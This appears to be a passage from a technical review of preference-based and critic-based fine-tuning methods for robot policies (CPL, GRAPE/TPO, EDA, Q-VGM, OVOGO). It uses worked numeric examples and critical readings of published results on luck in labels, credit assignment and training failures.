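Training needs no reward model, critic or new runs. Unlike in DPO, the two segments can start in different states, because regret compares each action with the alternatives in the same state. A segment in which the robot handles a difficult position well can therefore be preferred to one in which it handles an easy position badly, even if only the second gets the mug onto the shelf. But this works only if the labels follow regret. If people prefer runs that end with the mug on the shelf, they will favour runs with easy starts, and training will reinforce the actions in those runs even when the easy start accounts for the success.

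When comparisons are limited, many policies can have the same loss. Hejna and colleagues give the example of one state with three actions, in which people have compared only the first two and preferred each equally often. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both have a loss of 0.693, although the second usually takes an action that nobody has judged. To distinguish between such policies, they multiply the sum for the rejected segment by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the first policy has a loss of 0.88 and the second 1.43, so training favours actions that appear in the data.

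In the variant with a reference policy μ, each log π(a|s) becomes log( π(a|s)/μ(a|s) ). For segments that consist of one action and share a state, this is exactly the DPO loss, so the variant extends DPO to many steps. The loss still depends only on a difference, so the variant does not break the tie on its own, and Hejna and colleagues combined it with λ = 0.75. The variant also now assumes that people measure regret against the best policy that stays close to μ. They suggest that this might be true of people who have only ever seen a fixed set of behaviours, but it is an odd assumption about someone judging a robot in their own kitchen. Still, a developer with a large pretrained policy would probably want this variant, since the plain loss does not refer to the pretrained model.

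CPL provably finds π* given unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model. With any amount of data, it also provably learns a policy that is optimal for some reward function. The second guarantee does not show that this reward resembles what anyone wants, because every policy is optimal for the reward α log π.

### How well CPL works

The main experiments used six simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or picking an object from a bin. The data were 64-step segments of runs by policies that succeeded 16% to 60% of the time. The main baseline, P-IQL, learns a reward model from the same labels and then applies offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded data without new runs.

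With 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the policy received the positions of objects as numbers. When it received camera images, CPL and P-IQL did about equally well on most tasks. With 2,500 segments and a label for every possible pair, CPL beat P-IQL on four of the six image tasks and tied on a fifth. CPL also trained in 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for P-IQL.

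The labels for these segments came not from people but from a critic trained with the true reward until its policy succeeded every time. Labelling every pair among 2,500 segments takes about 3.1 million comparisons. The method therefore still depended on a learned value function, which was used to produce the labels. Several ways of calculating regret with this critic are equivalent in theory but gave conflicting labels in practice. The reported success rates also come from the best point on each learning curve, which a developer could find only by testing the policy repeatedly during training.

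A smaller experiment used real human comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots, with 100 comparisons for each "expert" dataset and 500 for each "replay" dataset. A score of 100 corresponds to an expert policy. The Preference Transformer is another method that learns a reward model first.

| Dataset | CPL | P-IQL | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 109.2 | 99.9 | 110.2 |
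| Walker, replay | 48.3 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| Hopper, expert | 109.1 | 88.6 | 86.7 |
| Hopper, replay | 72.4 | 60.2 | 78.9 |

On average, CPL scores 85, P-IQL 80 and the Preference Transformer 88. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the poor result on the second dataset comes from its labels, which a single person produced using a planned set of rules that may not match regret. If so, the choice between the two models of preference has practical consequences. Because there were so few human labels, they also had to train a network to predict which of two segments a person would prefer, and they used it to label the rest of the data. They stress that this network is not a reward model because it compares whole segments, but like a reward model, it extends a few human judgements to new behaviour.

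All of these policies were Gaussian. In the robot-arm tests, the spread was fixed, so log π(a|s) was the negative squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. A diffusion or flow-matching policy would need a likelihood surrogate at each of the 64 steps, and the surrogate's errors would add up. Memory is also a problem, because a batch of 96 comparisons already contains 12,288 states.

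Two other methods from 2023 also avoid a reward model. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An et al.) scores a segment by how close the policy's actions would be to the recorded ones, and trains the policy to score preferred segments higher. CPL's λ and preference predictor come from this paper. With fixed-spread Gaussian policies the two losses are similar, and CPL mainly adds a derivation that explains why log-probability is a sensible score. *Beyond Reward* (Kang et al.) compresses each trajectory into a vector, trains a policy to reproduce the behaviour that a given vector describes, and uses the comparisons to find the vector for the most preferred behaviour. The comparisons therefore select among behaviours the policy can already imitate.

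### Luck in the labels

Regret and summed reward come apart further when the environment is unpredictable. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show why a language model is spared this problem. They treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. For the best policy under a KL penalty, every step then satisfies

β log( π*(aₜ|sₜ)/μ(aₜ|sₜ) ) = r(sₜ,aₜ) + V*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ)

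When you add this up over a complete answer, each intermediate V* cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The only value term left is V*(s₀), since the value after the last token is zero. Two answers to the same prompt share s₀, so V*(s₀) cancels when you compare them, just as log Z(s) does in the original derivation, and the result is the ordinary DPO loss.

The cancellation relies on the fact that a token completely determines the next state, which is the old text with that token added. For a robot, the first V* in the equation has to be an average over all the states that might follow. The mug may slip or hold after exactly the same command. Each step then leaves behind the difference between the value of the state that occurred and the average value of the states that could have occurred. That difference is luck, and it does not cancel between two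 runs. (A token-based robot policy is like a language model while it writes out the tokens of one action, but not from one action to the next.)

To see how much luck can matter, suppose action A gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal chance and action B always gives 6. B has the higher expected reward, 6 compared with 5. If people compare expected rewards, then under the Bradley–Terry model they choose B with probability σ(6 − 5), or 73%. If they compare the actual rewards, they choose B 2% of the time when A gives 10 and 99.8% of the time when it gives 0, which averages 51%. A policy that started with equal probabilities and trained on the labels from actual rewards with β = 1 would choose B 51% of the time instead of 73%.

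More data does not help, because extra comparisons only measure the 51% more precisely. The labels can even favour the wrong action. If A gives a reward of 20 with a probability of 40% and otherwise nothing, its average reward is 8, which is 2 more than B's. People who judge outcomes would still choose B 60% of the time, because B wins whenever A gives nothing, and the size of a win hardly affects the label.

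Knox and colleagues prove a stricter version for judges who always prefer the higher summed reward. For example, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives either −10 or a positive reward R, with equal probability. Such a judge ranks the risky win first, the safe action second and the risky loss last, whether R is 9 or 11. But the risky action is the right choice only if R is 11, so no number of these labels can show which action is right. A judge who went by regret would rank the two risky outcomes equally, placing both above the safe action if R is 11 and below it if R is 9.

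The problem affects any method that ranks finished runs by how they turned out, including by success or failure. DPA-OMF, the method for simulated traffic, also adds up log-ratios over a rollout, but the problem hardly affects it because the model generates the movement of every road user. CPL's loss remains valid when the environment is random, but its labels may not be. Hejna and colleagues calculated regret from the rewards and final state of each segment, which is correct only if nothing is random. This was harmless in their simulator, but it would make some labels wrong in a kitchen.

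Developers can address this by labelling the decision rather than its outcome. With a critic, they can compare Q*(s,a) with V*(s), since a Q-value averages over luck. Without one, they can repeat each action and compare the average results. Trying A ten times would raise the share of labels for B from 51% to 67%, but would require resetting the robot ten times for one label. Asking people to ignore luck might also help. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, and that instructions and the labelling interface influence which they judge, but they could not test this because their delivery game had no randomness.

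### Assigning credit to single steps

Even a correct label on a whole run doesn't show which step was at fault. Suppose a robot grasps a mug well and carries it well but lets go too early, so the run loses the comparison. A loss on trajectories depends only on the sum of the log-ratios in each run. With the same preferred run, log-ratios of 0, 0 and −3 for the grasp, the carry and the release therefore give the same loss as −1, −1 and −1, even though the first set penalizes only the release and the second makes the robot worse at grasping and carrying.

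The gradient pushes down equally on the log-probability of every step in the rejected run and pushes up equally on every step in the preferred run, so it does not favour the first set either. Small changes spread over many steps are also an easy way to lower the loss. In a run of 100 steps with seven tokens each, lowering the log-probability of all 700 tokens by 0.01 lowers the sum by 7. To achieve the same change with the release alone, the policy would have to make that action about 1,100 times less likely.

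A large number of comparisons can correct this. If good grasps occurred equally often in winning and losing runs, the changes to their probability would cancel, while the early release would still become less likely overall. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any reward for single tokens, as long as both answers start from the same prompt and run to the end. How closely the learned reward matches the true one depends on the data.

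Their evidence that it happens in practice is encouraging but limited. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using DPO on whole summaries, then gave it a correct summary of a post about a job interview. They then changed the salary offer to an absurd 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The implicit reward was low for the tokens in the two errors and stayed similar for the rest of the summary. They describe this as a qualitative sign and call for larger studies.

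Faulty steps are harder to separate from good ones in robotics. The same word can appear in thousands of summaries, but a robot arm never visits exactly the same state twice. If one good grasp appears in a preferred segment and another in a rejected one, training raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second, and these effects cancel only to the extent that the network treats the two situations as similar. CPL did better on five of the six simulated tasks when each segment was used in more comparisons, as one would expect if contrasts with many other segments help to isolate the faulty steps. Shorter segments also help to locate the fault, but they usually end before the result is visible. The judge then has to estimate how promising the final state is, so the preference model again needs to account for regret.

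### GRAPE

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, applied a loss on whole trajectories to the token-based policy OpenVLA. They call the loss trajectory-wise preference optimisation (TPO):

L(π) = −E[ log σ( β Σₜ log( π(aₜ⁺|sₜ⁺)/μ(aₜ⁺|sₜ⁺) ) − β Σₜ log( π(aₜ⁻|sₜ⁻)/μ(aₜ⁻|sₜ⁻) ) ) ]

With a discount factor of 1, this formula is the same as CPL's reference variant without λ. The interpretation differs because TPO assumes that the labels compare the total reward of two runs from the same initial state.

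The derivation treats a whole run as DPO treats an answer. The environment's probabilities p(s′|s,a) appear in both π's and μ's likelihood of the run, so they cancel in the ratio and leave only the action probabilities. However, the formula for the best distribution over runs still multiplies each run's probability by exp(reward/β), even when the reward came from luck. In the example where A yields 10 or 0 and the alternative yields 6, with β = 1 and a reference that takes A half the time, lucky A runs would make up 96% of that distribution. No policy can achieve this, since A yields 10 only half the time. Zhang and colleagues describe their loss as equivalent to the original objective, but that is true only when the environment is deterministic.

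GRAPE collects and ranks its own data:

1. The current policy attempts each task many times.
2. A vision-language model divides the task into stages, such as grasping and placing, and a vision model marks key points in the scene. A language model then writes a cost function for each stage, for example one that penalises coming close to an obstacle.
3. Each run gets a score, R = λ₁ · log π(run) + λ₂ · exp(−total cost) + λ₃ · success, where success is 1 or 0.
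4. The best m runs of each task form pairs with the worst m, which gives m² pairs.
5. The policy trains on these pairs with TPO, and the cycle repeats.

The paper introduces the cost term to reflect how mistakes in early stages affect later ones. It multiplies exp(−cost) over the stages, but the product equals exp(−total cost), so the order of the stages makes no difference. The first term, the policy's own log-likelihood of the run, tends to be lower for longer runs. If every action has a probability of 0.5, a run of 70 steps scores −48.5 and a run of 80 steps scores −55.5. Before weighting, those ten extra steps count seven times as much as success, so λ₁ has to be small for the ranking to reflect anything besides run length and the actions the policy already favors.

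Removing parts of the score shows what each contributed. The figures are averages over familiar tasks and three kinds of unfamiliar tasks in simulation.

| Ranking | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 27.5% |
| Random success preferred to random failure | 34.6% |
| Full score without success | 34.4% |
| Full score without costs | 36.8% |
| Full score without the policy's log-likelihood | 38.6% |
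| Full score | 43.1% |

Nearly half of the improvement came from pairing successful trajectories with failed ones. This needs no language model or cost functions, but it does need a way to detect success, which is much easier in a simulator than on a real tabletop.

On a real robot, with ten trials on each of 30 tasks, GRAPE succeeded 50.3% of the time, compared with 32.3% for supervised fine-tuning and 39.3% for DPO with single-step preferences. The paper's headline gains of 52% and 58% are relative increases, not percentage points. GRAPE's 11-point lead over DPO is unlikely to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say the trajectory loss avoids the noise in single-step labels. But the two methods also used different labels, so a better ranking could explain part of the lead.

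The researchers could also steer the real robot towards different goals by changing the thresholds in the cost functions.

| Training goal | Collision rate | Steps per run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 53.3% | 142 | 34.6% |
| Safety | 29.8% | 146 | 54.3% |
| Efficiency | 58.5% | 126 | 51.7% |
| Task completion | 38.6% | 132 | 58.5% |

The policy trained for efficiency was the fastest, but it collided more often than before. As with the traffic features, the designers get the behavior that the score rewards, and here a language model writes much of the score. GRAPE trains no reward model of its own, but its score works as a reward function, and pretrained models supply several of its parts.

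GRAPE also ranks runs by task. If the objects start in different places across attempts at a task, a run with the mug close to the shelf is more likely to end in the top group than one with the mug behind a bottle. V*(s₀) then differs between the two runs and stays in the loss. Ranking only runs that share a starting arrangement would avoid this.

Later studies have found smaller benefits from comparing whole trajectories. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, TPO barely helped in simulation and helped more on a real robot, but training on their own labels for single actions worked better in both settings. Wu and colleagues' FlowPRO also did better than TPO. Both teams were testing TPO as a rival to their own method, so they may not have tuned it as carefully. Still, one would expect these results given the credit assignment problem, because their operators' interventions tie the labels to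 the seconds around a mistake, while TPO gives every step of a run the same label.

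## Training on actions scored by a Q-function

When whole runs are labeled, luck affects the outcome and it is unclear which action caused it. Scoring individual actions with a critic can avoid both problems. The critic can score several actions in the same state without a robot carrying them out, so Z(s) cancels exactly when those actions are compared. Its Q-values also account for later consequences, such as a mug slipping ten seconds after a poor grasp. This approach requires someone to define a reward and a network to learn Q-values from it.

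### How a critic learns from recordings

Recordings contain rewards only for actions that somebody took. If a critic searched each state for the best possible next action, it would often pick an unfamiliar action that it happened to overestimate, and the error would spread to earlier states. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Chen and colleagues use for their critic, never evaluates an unrecorded action during training. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, set out its two losses. One network learns Q(s,a) by regression on

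r(s,a) + γ V(s′)

where s′ is the next state. Over many updates, this passes the reward for a mug on the shelf back to the grasp that made it possible. A second network learns V(s) from the Q-values of recorded actions by minimising

E[ w · (Q(s,a) − V(s))² ], with w = η if Q(s,a) > V(s), and w = 1 − η otherwise

At η = 0.5, V(s) is the average over recorded actions, which is 0.7 for the rim, body and handle grasps. A higher η penalises underestimates more, so V(s) moves towards the best recorded action. V(s) is 1.5 at η = 0.9 and approaches 2 as η approaches 1. The critic therefore scores a grasp as if the robot will go on to act almost as well as its best recordings, rather than as the behaviour model does on average.

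### Efficient Diffusion Alignment

Chen and colleagues call their method Efficient Diffusion Alignment (EDA). It has five steps.

1. Pretrain the behaviour model μ on states and actions, without rewards.
2. Train a critic on the same recordings with their rewards.
3. In a selection of recorded states, draw K actions from μ, discard the recorded action, and let the critic score the samples. The main experiments used K = 16.
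4. Convert the K scores into targets that add up to 1.
5. Start the policy π as a copy of μ and train its log-ratios to match the targets.

The target for action k is the softmax of its score, and the policy's prediction is the softmax of its implicit reward:

pₖ = exp(Q(s,aₖ)) / Σᵢ exp(Q(s,aᵢ))

qₖ = exp(β log(π(aₖ|s)/μ(aₖ|s))) / Σᵢ exp(β log(π(aᵢ|s)/μ(aᵢ|s)))

The loss is the cross-entropy between them, as in a classifier that has to guess which of K actions is best:

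L(π) = −E[ Σₖ pₖ log qₖ ]

The bottleneck network supplies the log-likelihoods, for which EDA first adds noise to all K actions at the same noise level.

Suppose that K = 3 and the samples happen to include each grasp once.

| Grasp | Q-value | Prediction at the start | EDA target | Target if only the winner counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rim | 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Body | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0 |
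| Handle | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

The policy starts as a copy of μ, so all the log-ratios are 0, the predictions are equal and the loss is log 3, about 1.10. With 16 actions the loss would start at log 16, about 2.77, which is a useful check on the code. Training raises the log-ratio of the handle and lowers the other two until the predictions match the targets, where the loss is 0.83.

The targets determine the log-ratios and are not themselves the probabilities with which the robot will use each grasp. At β = 1, the log-ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Multiplying μ by their exponentials gives 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, the same π* as before.

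The targets also depend on the scale of the rewards. If a mug on the shelf earned 1 instead of 2, the targets would be 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51, and β would have to be 0.5 to produce the same policy.

### Full scores or only the winner

With K = 2 and all the weight on the winner, the loss becomes

−log[ exp(r⁺) / (exp(r⁺) + exp(r⁻)) ] = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the implicit rewards of the two actions. This is the DPO loss. If K = 2 but the scores are kept, the targets for handle against rim are 0.88 and 0.12, which are exactly the shares of people who would choose each grasp under the Bradley–Terry model. EDA on two actions is therefore DPO averaged over an unlimited number of votes. It therefore avoids the ever-widening reward gap that labels from a fixed rule cause.

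Winner-only targets discard more information as K grows. With Q-values of 0, 1.99 and 2, the targets are still (0, 0, 1), so training makes both the useless rim grasp and a body grip that scores almost as high as the winner less likely. EDA's targets would be (0.06, 0.47, 0.47).

Chen and colleagues compared full-score and winner-only targets on nine simulated walking tasks. Full scores generally did better, and the gap widened as K increased. They explain that the top scorer among many samples is more likely to lie outside the recorded behaviour, where the critic is unreliable. Critic errors alone would produce the same pattern. If all the actions are equally good and the critic's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score is on average 0.56 too high with two actions and 1.77 too high with 16. EDA is less sensitive to such errors. If the critic scores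 one of 16 equally good actions 1 too high, that action's target is 0.15 under EDA and 1 under the winner-only rule, compared with 0.06 if the critic had made no error.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) apply the same loss to language models in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. They call it InfoNCA and divide the scores by a second temperature, α, before the softmax. As α approaches 0, all the weight moves to the highest-scoring answer, so with K = 2 the loss reduces to DPO. They also point out that scoring K answers takes K evaluations, whereas comparing every pair takes K(K − 1)/2, or 120 for 16 answers.

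The InfoNCA experiments suggest that part of the benefit comes from using more answers, even without their scores. On MT-bench, a test of conversation, InfoNCA scored 7.63 and ordinary DPO 7.34. Training DPO on all six pairs of four answers gave 7.38, which suggests that the scores help. But in direct comparisons with ordinary DPO, a version of DPO with three pairs per prompt won 58.1% of the time, and InfoNCA won 56.9%.

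### Conditions for convergence

With unlimited data and network capacity, EDA converges to π* on clean actions for any K ≥ 2. The conditions for noised actions are stricter (K → ∞ and β = 1), and each has a different cause.

K matters because each target's denominator, Σ exp(Q), varies from one set of samples to the next. A set of good actions therefore gets too little weight relative to a set of bad ones, and this variation disappears only when K is very large.

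The condition on β arises because EDA averages over the possible starting actions before applying the power 1/β, while the correct weight requires applying the power first. Suppose a noisy action is equally likely to have started as a handle grasp or a rim grasp. At β = 0.5, its correct weight relative to μ is the average of exp(2/0.5) and exp(0/0.5), which is 27.8. EDA averages exp(2) and exp(0) and raises the result to the power 1/β, which gives 17.6. Noisy actions that could lead to a good grasp therefore get too small a weight.

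Neither condition held in most of the experiments. K was 16, and β was 1 on only two of the 16 tasks and ranged from 0.1 to 5 on the others. A possible remedy for β, suggested by InfoNCA's second temperature, is to divide the scores by the desired temperature before the softmax and leave the coefficient on the log-ratios at 1. At low temperatures this makes the targets sharper, so a small K would do more harm.

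### Results on D4RL

Chen and colleagues tested EDA on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data for simulated control tasks such as making legged robots walk, steering an ant-like robot through a maze and operating a kitchen. A score of 100 corresponds to an expert policy. The other methods in the table also use diffusion policies, except for IQL, which trains a Gaussian policy.

| Method | Walking (9 tasks) | Maze (4 tasks) | Kitchen (3 tasks) | Overall |
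|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDA | 87.3 | 84.3 | 72.0 | 83.7 |
| Diffusion-QL | 88.0 | 78.7 | 69.0 | 82.1 |
| QGPO | 86.6 | 84.6 | 58.1 | 80.7 |
| IDQL | 82.1 | 85.9 | – | – |
| IQL | 76.9 | 72.7 | 53.3 | 71.4 |

EDA has the highest overall score, but it leads only on the kitchen tasks. Diffusion-QL is slightly ahead on the walking tasks, and IDQL and QGPO are ahead on the maze tasks. EDA's overall lead over Diffusion-QL is 1.6 points, while the standard deviation of its score on a single task across training runs is as high as 10 points. EDA is the only method that is competitive on every group of tasks, but the table doesn't show that it is clearly better.

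According to the appendix, Chen and colleagues obtained these scores with a β chosen separately for each task. The robot also drew four actions at a time from the fine-tuned policy and carried out the one with the highest Q-value, so the table measures fine-tuning and selection together. The paper's plots of data use and training speed don't include the selection.

Those plots support the efficiency claim. Fine-tuning converged in about 20,000 gradient steps on most tasks, compared with a million for pretraining. On the walking tasks, EDA kept about 95% of its performance with 1% of the labelled data, and still beat several methods that used all of it.

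The 1% refers only to the states used in fine-tuning. The critic that labelled them was trained on the whole dataset, including the rewards. IQL used the same critic, so the comparison was a fair test of how well each method turns scores into a policy. But it doesn't show that EDA would work if only 1% of the recordings had rewards. People couldn't easily replace the critic either, because 10,000 states with 16 actions each require 160,000 scores.

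### Whether the critic is a reward model

EDA's critic plays the role of a reward model, but it is more fragile in one respect. A reward model learns directly from people's choices, whereas the critic learns partly from its own estimates of V(s′), so early errors can cause later ones. When nobody can write down the reward, as with folding a shirt nicely, the critic would also need a reward model first.

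The critic is separate from the policy. IQL trains it without reference to the policy, so a developer can check it, replace it or use it for several policies. Chen and colleagues ran EDA with three kinds of critic, and other researchers have used one critic for several competing methods. The scoring happens before fine-tuning starts, so the loss is as simple and stable as a classifier's.

This reply concerns convenience, and the judgement of actions still comes from the critic. EDA no longer trains the policy with reinforcement learning, but it still trains the critic that way. Reuse is also limited, since a critic trained on putting mugs on shelves can't judge actions on shirts. If the developer also uses the critic to select actions, as in the D4RL table, the critic has to run on the robot.

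### Other ways to use the same scores

Weighted regression, the simplest alternative, imitates the recorded actions again but gives each one a weight that grows with its advantage:

L(π) = −E[ exp(A(s,a)/β) · log π(a|s) ]

*FlowAWR* (2026) derives this loss and DPO's from the same formula for π*, so with unlimited data both lead to the same policy. With real data they differ, because a robot rarely visits a state twice and each state usually has only one recorded action. If that action is a rim grasp with an advantage of −0.7, its weight is 0.50, so training still makes it more likely, though only half as strongly as it would an average action. EDA would compare the rim grasp with other samples in that state and make it less likely.

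Weighted regression has the advantage that the critic scores only actions in the dataset. Its drawback, according to *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that the policy can't learn actions better than those. The paper's method uses the critic to improve each recorded action slightly, then trains the policy to imitate the result.

Park and colleagues compared weighted regression with a policy gradient, which adjusts the policy so that its mean action gets a higher Q-value while an imitation term keeps it close to the data. With the same critics, the policy gradient did as well or better in 15 of 16 settings, and in one simulated running task it scored 131 to weighted regression's 78. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) found that which method does better depends on the critic. In a maze, switching from weighted regression to the policy gradient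 raised the best score from 0.83 to 0.99 with one critic and lowered it from 0.84 to 0.58 with another. Neither study settles which method is better for generative policies, because the mean of several good actions can be a bad action. If a robot hand can pass a post on either side, the mean action moves it into the post.

Methods that use a guidance network, such as QGPO, leave μ unchanged. The network learns to estimate the value of each noisy action, and its gradient steers every denoising step towards better actions. EDA is closely related, because the difference between its two bottleneck networks, f_π − f_μ, serves as the guidance network, and its convergence proof uses results from the work on QGPO. But EDA starts from the pretrained policy instead of training a guidance network from scratch, which probably explains why it needed less labelled data than QGPO in the efficiency tests.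 EDA also doesn't need a second network when the robot acts.

Rejection sampling requires no fine-tuning. The robot draws N actions from μ and carries out the one with the highest Q-value. With four samples, it would take the handle 59% of the time, the body 35% and the rim 6%, a better result than π* at β = 1. *Value Flows* (2025) notes that this also implicitly limits the KL divergence from μ. For four samples, the divergence is at most 0.64. IDQL, the best method in the maze, relies on rejection sampling, and *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) still treats it as a standard technique. However, the robot has to draw N samples and score each with the critic every time it acts. It is also likely to miss rare actions. If μ uses a hook once in a thousand attempts, the hook would appear among four samples only 0.4% of the time.

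### Regression on score gaps

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025), in *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (BPR), replace the classifier with a regression. They start from a loss developed for language models, which asks the difference between two log-ratios to equal the difference between two scores:

[ f(s,a₁) − f(s,a₂) − λ( log(π(a₁|s)/π_ref(a₁|s)) − log(π(a₂|s)/π_ref(a₂|s)) ) ]²

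If f were the Q-value and π_ref the behaviour model, a Q-value gap of 2 between handle and rim would require a log-ratio gap of 2/λ. Like EDA, this loss preserves how much better one action is than another.

BPR then swaps the roles of the critic and the behaviour model. The reference becomes a distribution proportional to exp(Q), and the score f becomes the log-likelihood under the behaviour model, up to a constant that cancels. The best policy is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)) · μ(a|s)^(1/λ). At λ = 1, the value used in the main experiments, this is the same π* that EDA approaches at β = 1. At other values, λ changes the weight of the behaviour model rather than that of the critic.

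BPR trains a new policy together with the critic, rather than fine-tuning a pretrained one. It draws the pairs of actions for training from the new policy and uses the imitator only for scoring.

BPR scored well, averaging 91.3 on the nine walking tasks and 88.6 on the four mazes that EDA was tested on, without tuning λ for each task. These figures come from a separate study with its own critic, so they don't isolate the effect of the loss. Of the nine tasks with camera images, BPR had the best average score on three, and plain imitation beat it on all three humanoid robot tasks.

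The paper's theoretical guarantee is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the combined score Q + (log μ)/λ never ranks an action above one that μ takes more often. This assumption fails for the three grasps at λ = 1, because μ uses the rim most often. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt say that tuning λ can satisfy the assumption, but here that would require a λ of about 0.4 or less, and the policy would then still use the rim most often.

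### Critics for large robot policies

Two methods from 2026 use critics to fine-tune π₀.₅, the flow-matching VLA, but neither uses a DPO loss. *Q-VGM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows the critic's gradient, which shows how to change an action to raise its Q-value. Diffusion-QL uses this gradient in the obvious way, by differentiating through all ten denoising steps. On the LIBERO benchmark, online training with Diffusion-QL reduced π₀.₅'s success rate from 84.6% to 77.7%, and without its imitation term the rate fell to 36.1%. Diffusion-QL's narrow lead over EDA in simulated walking evidently doesn't carry over to a large policy.

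Q-VGM avoids the long chain of derivatives by giving the policy a new velocity to imitate. In each of the last five denoising steps, the algorithm does the following.

1. Predict the finished action by following the frozen reference policy's current velocity to the end.
2. Move the predicted action up the critic's gradient in at most three small steps, and stop as soon as a step fails to raise the Q-value.
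3. Divide the total shift by the remaining flow time, and add the result to the reference velocity.
4. Train the policy to output this corrected velocity.

If 0.2 of the flow time remains and the action should move by 0.05, the correction is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. Computing it requires neither likelihoods nor a surrogate for them. The prediction in the first step is accurate only late in denoising, and applying the correction at all ten denoising steps lowered success from 99.8% to 96.2% in a later online test.

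Wang and colleagues first trained π₀.₅ on a few demonstrations of each task, then collected 150 attempts for each of four sets of simulated tasks and 100 for each of three real-world tasks that use two robot arms. The methods below all learned from these attempts. RECAP trains the policy by imitation, with an extra input that indicates whether the recorded action had a high advantage.

| Method | Simulation | Real robot, successes in 60 trials |
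|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 84.6% | 40 |
| Imitation of successful attempts | 85.1% | 47 |
| RECAP | 86.1% | 48 |
| Best of eight samples | 86.5% | 49 |
| Critic gradient applied while acting | 87.5% | 49 |
| Q-VGM | 90.7% | 59 |

The last three methods share one critic, so differences between them come from how they use it. Q-VGM's lead on the real robot is too large to be due to chance, though every trial began from a familiar arrangement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the critic's gradient is most reliable near recorded actions.

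*OVOGO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses only the critic's scores. As in EDA, the policy generates several actions for one recorded state and the critic compares them, but *OVOGO* samples from the current policy, so the actions change as the policy does. Subtracting the group's average from each score removes what the actions have in common, so scores of 0, 1 and 2 become −1, 0 and 1. The critic has ten outputs that estimate the same Q-value, and an action affects training only if all ten agree on whether it is above or below average. The update makes above-average actions more likely and below-average ones less likely at one randomly chosen denoising step. That step includes random noise, so its likelihood has a simple formula.

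Yang and colleagues found that an ordinary critic gave such samples nearly equal scores. Fine-tuning with a critic trained only on recorded outcomes raised success on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, from 60.7% to 61.0%. EDA would have the same problem, because nearly equal scores give nearly equal targets. A lower β would amplify the critic's errors along with its signal.

To solve this, they also trained the critic on comparisons. For a successful attempt, the critic should score the recorded action highest, followed by a slightly altered copy, a more altered copy, and a random action. For a failed attempt, it only has to score the recorded action above a random one. The penalty for a wrong order has the form −log σ(score difference), which is DPO's loss applied to Q-values, and it stops once the difference reaches 1, the largest return possible in these tasks. With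 this critic, success on RoboTwin rose to 68.2%. A critic trained on the comparisons alone reduced it to 55.9%.

OVOGO also raised success from 27.5% to 36.9% on a benchmark for robot hands and from 71.4% to 78.4% on LIBERO. LWD, a competing method that uses critic gradients, reached 67.1% on RoboTwin, 32.4% on the robot-hand benchmark and 75.2% on LIBERO, so OVOGO's advantage is clear only on the robot-hand benchmark. On a real block-stacking task, OVOGO succeeded in 16 of 20 trials and LWD in 13, a difference that could easily be chance.

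The artificial comparisons rest on the assumption that changing a successful action usually makes it worse. Yang and colleagues tested this by perturbing the original policy's actions, and success fell from 60.7% to 56.1% with slight changes and to 49.4% with larger ones. This supports the assumption for small errors. But the critic also learns to prefer the recorded action to actions taken from other moments of the same task. If there are two good routes around an obstacle, some of those actions may belong to the other route, and the critic would learn to score them lower.

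## Preventing and detecting failures in training

Even with correct labels, fine-tuning can ruin a policy, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards and can fall while both actions become less likely. Suppose the preferred action has an implicit reward of −100 and the rejected action −110. The margin is 10, so the loss is −log σ(10), or about 0.00005, which is close to its minimum of zero. Rewards of 5 and −5 would give the same loss. But at β = 1, a reward of −100 means that the policy is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely than the reference to take the preferred action. Further training won't make the preferred action likely again, because the weight on this pair in the gradient is also about 0.00005.

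Adding the same constant to both log-likelihoods leaves the loss unchanged, which Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*.

A modest fall in a preferred action's implicit reward is acceptable. When people compare a rim grasp with a body grip, for example, the best policy π* makes both less likely because it shifts probability to the handle. But the fall should be limited. Under π*, an action's implicit reward equals its value minus β log Z(s), and β log Z(s) never exceeds the highest value in that state. An implicit reward of −100 for the preferred action would therefore be correct only if some other action were worth at least 100 more. If all values lie between 0 and 2, an implicit reward below −2 suggests a problem.

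### Why both actions become less likely

The two likelihoods come from the same network weights, so a step that lowers one also moves the other. Imagine a network with a single weight, and suppose that raising it slightly increases the log-likelihood of the preferred action by 1 and that of the rejected action by 2. To widen the gap in the right direction, training has to lower the weight. The preferred action then loses 1, the rejected action loses 2, and the margin improves by 1. With many weights, let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. A small DPO step on this pair changes log π(a⁺|s) in proportion to

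‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻

so the preferred action becomes less likely whenever the two gradients overlap strongly enough for this to be negative.

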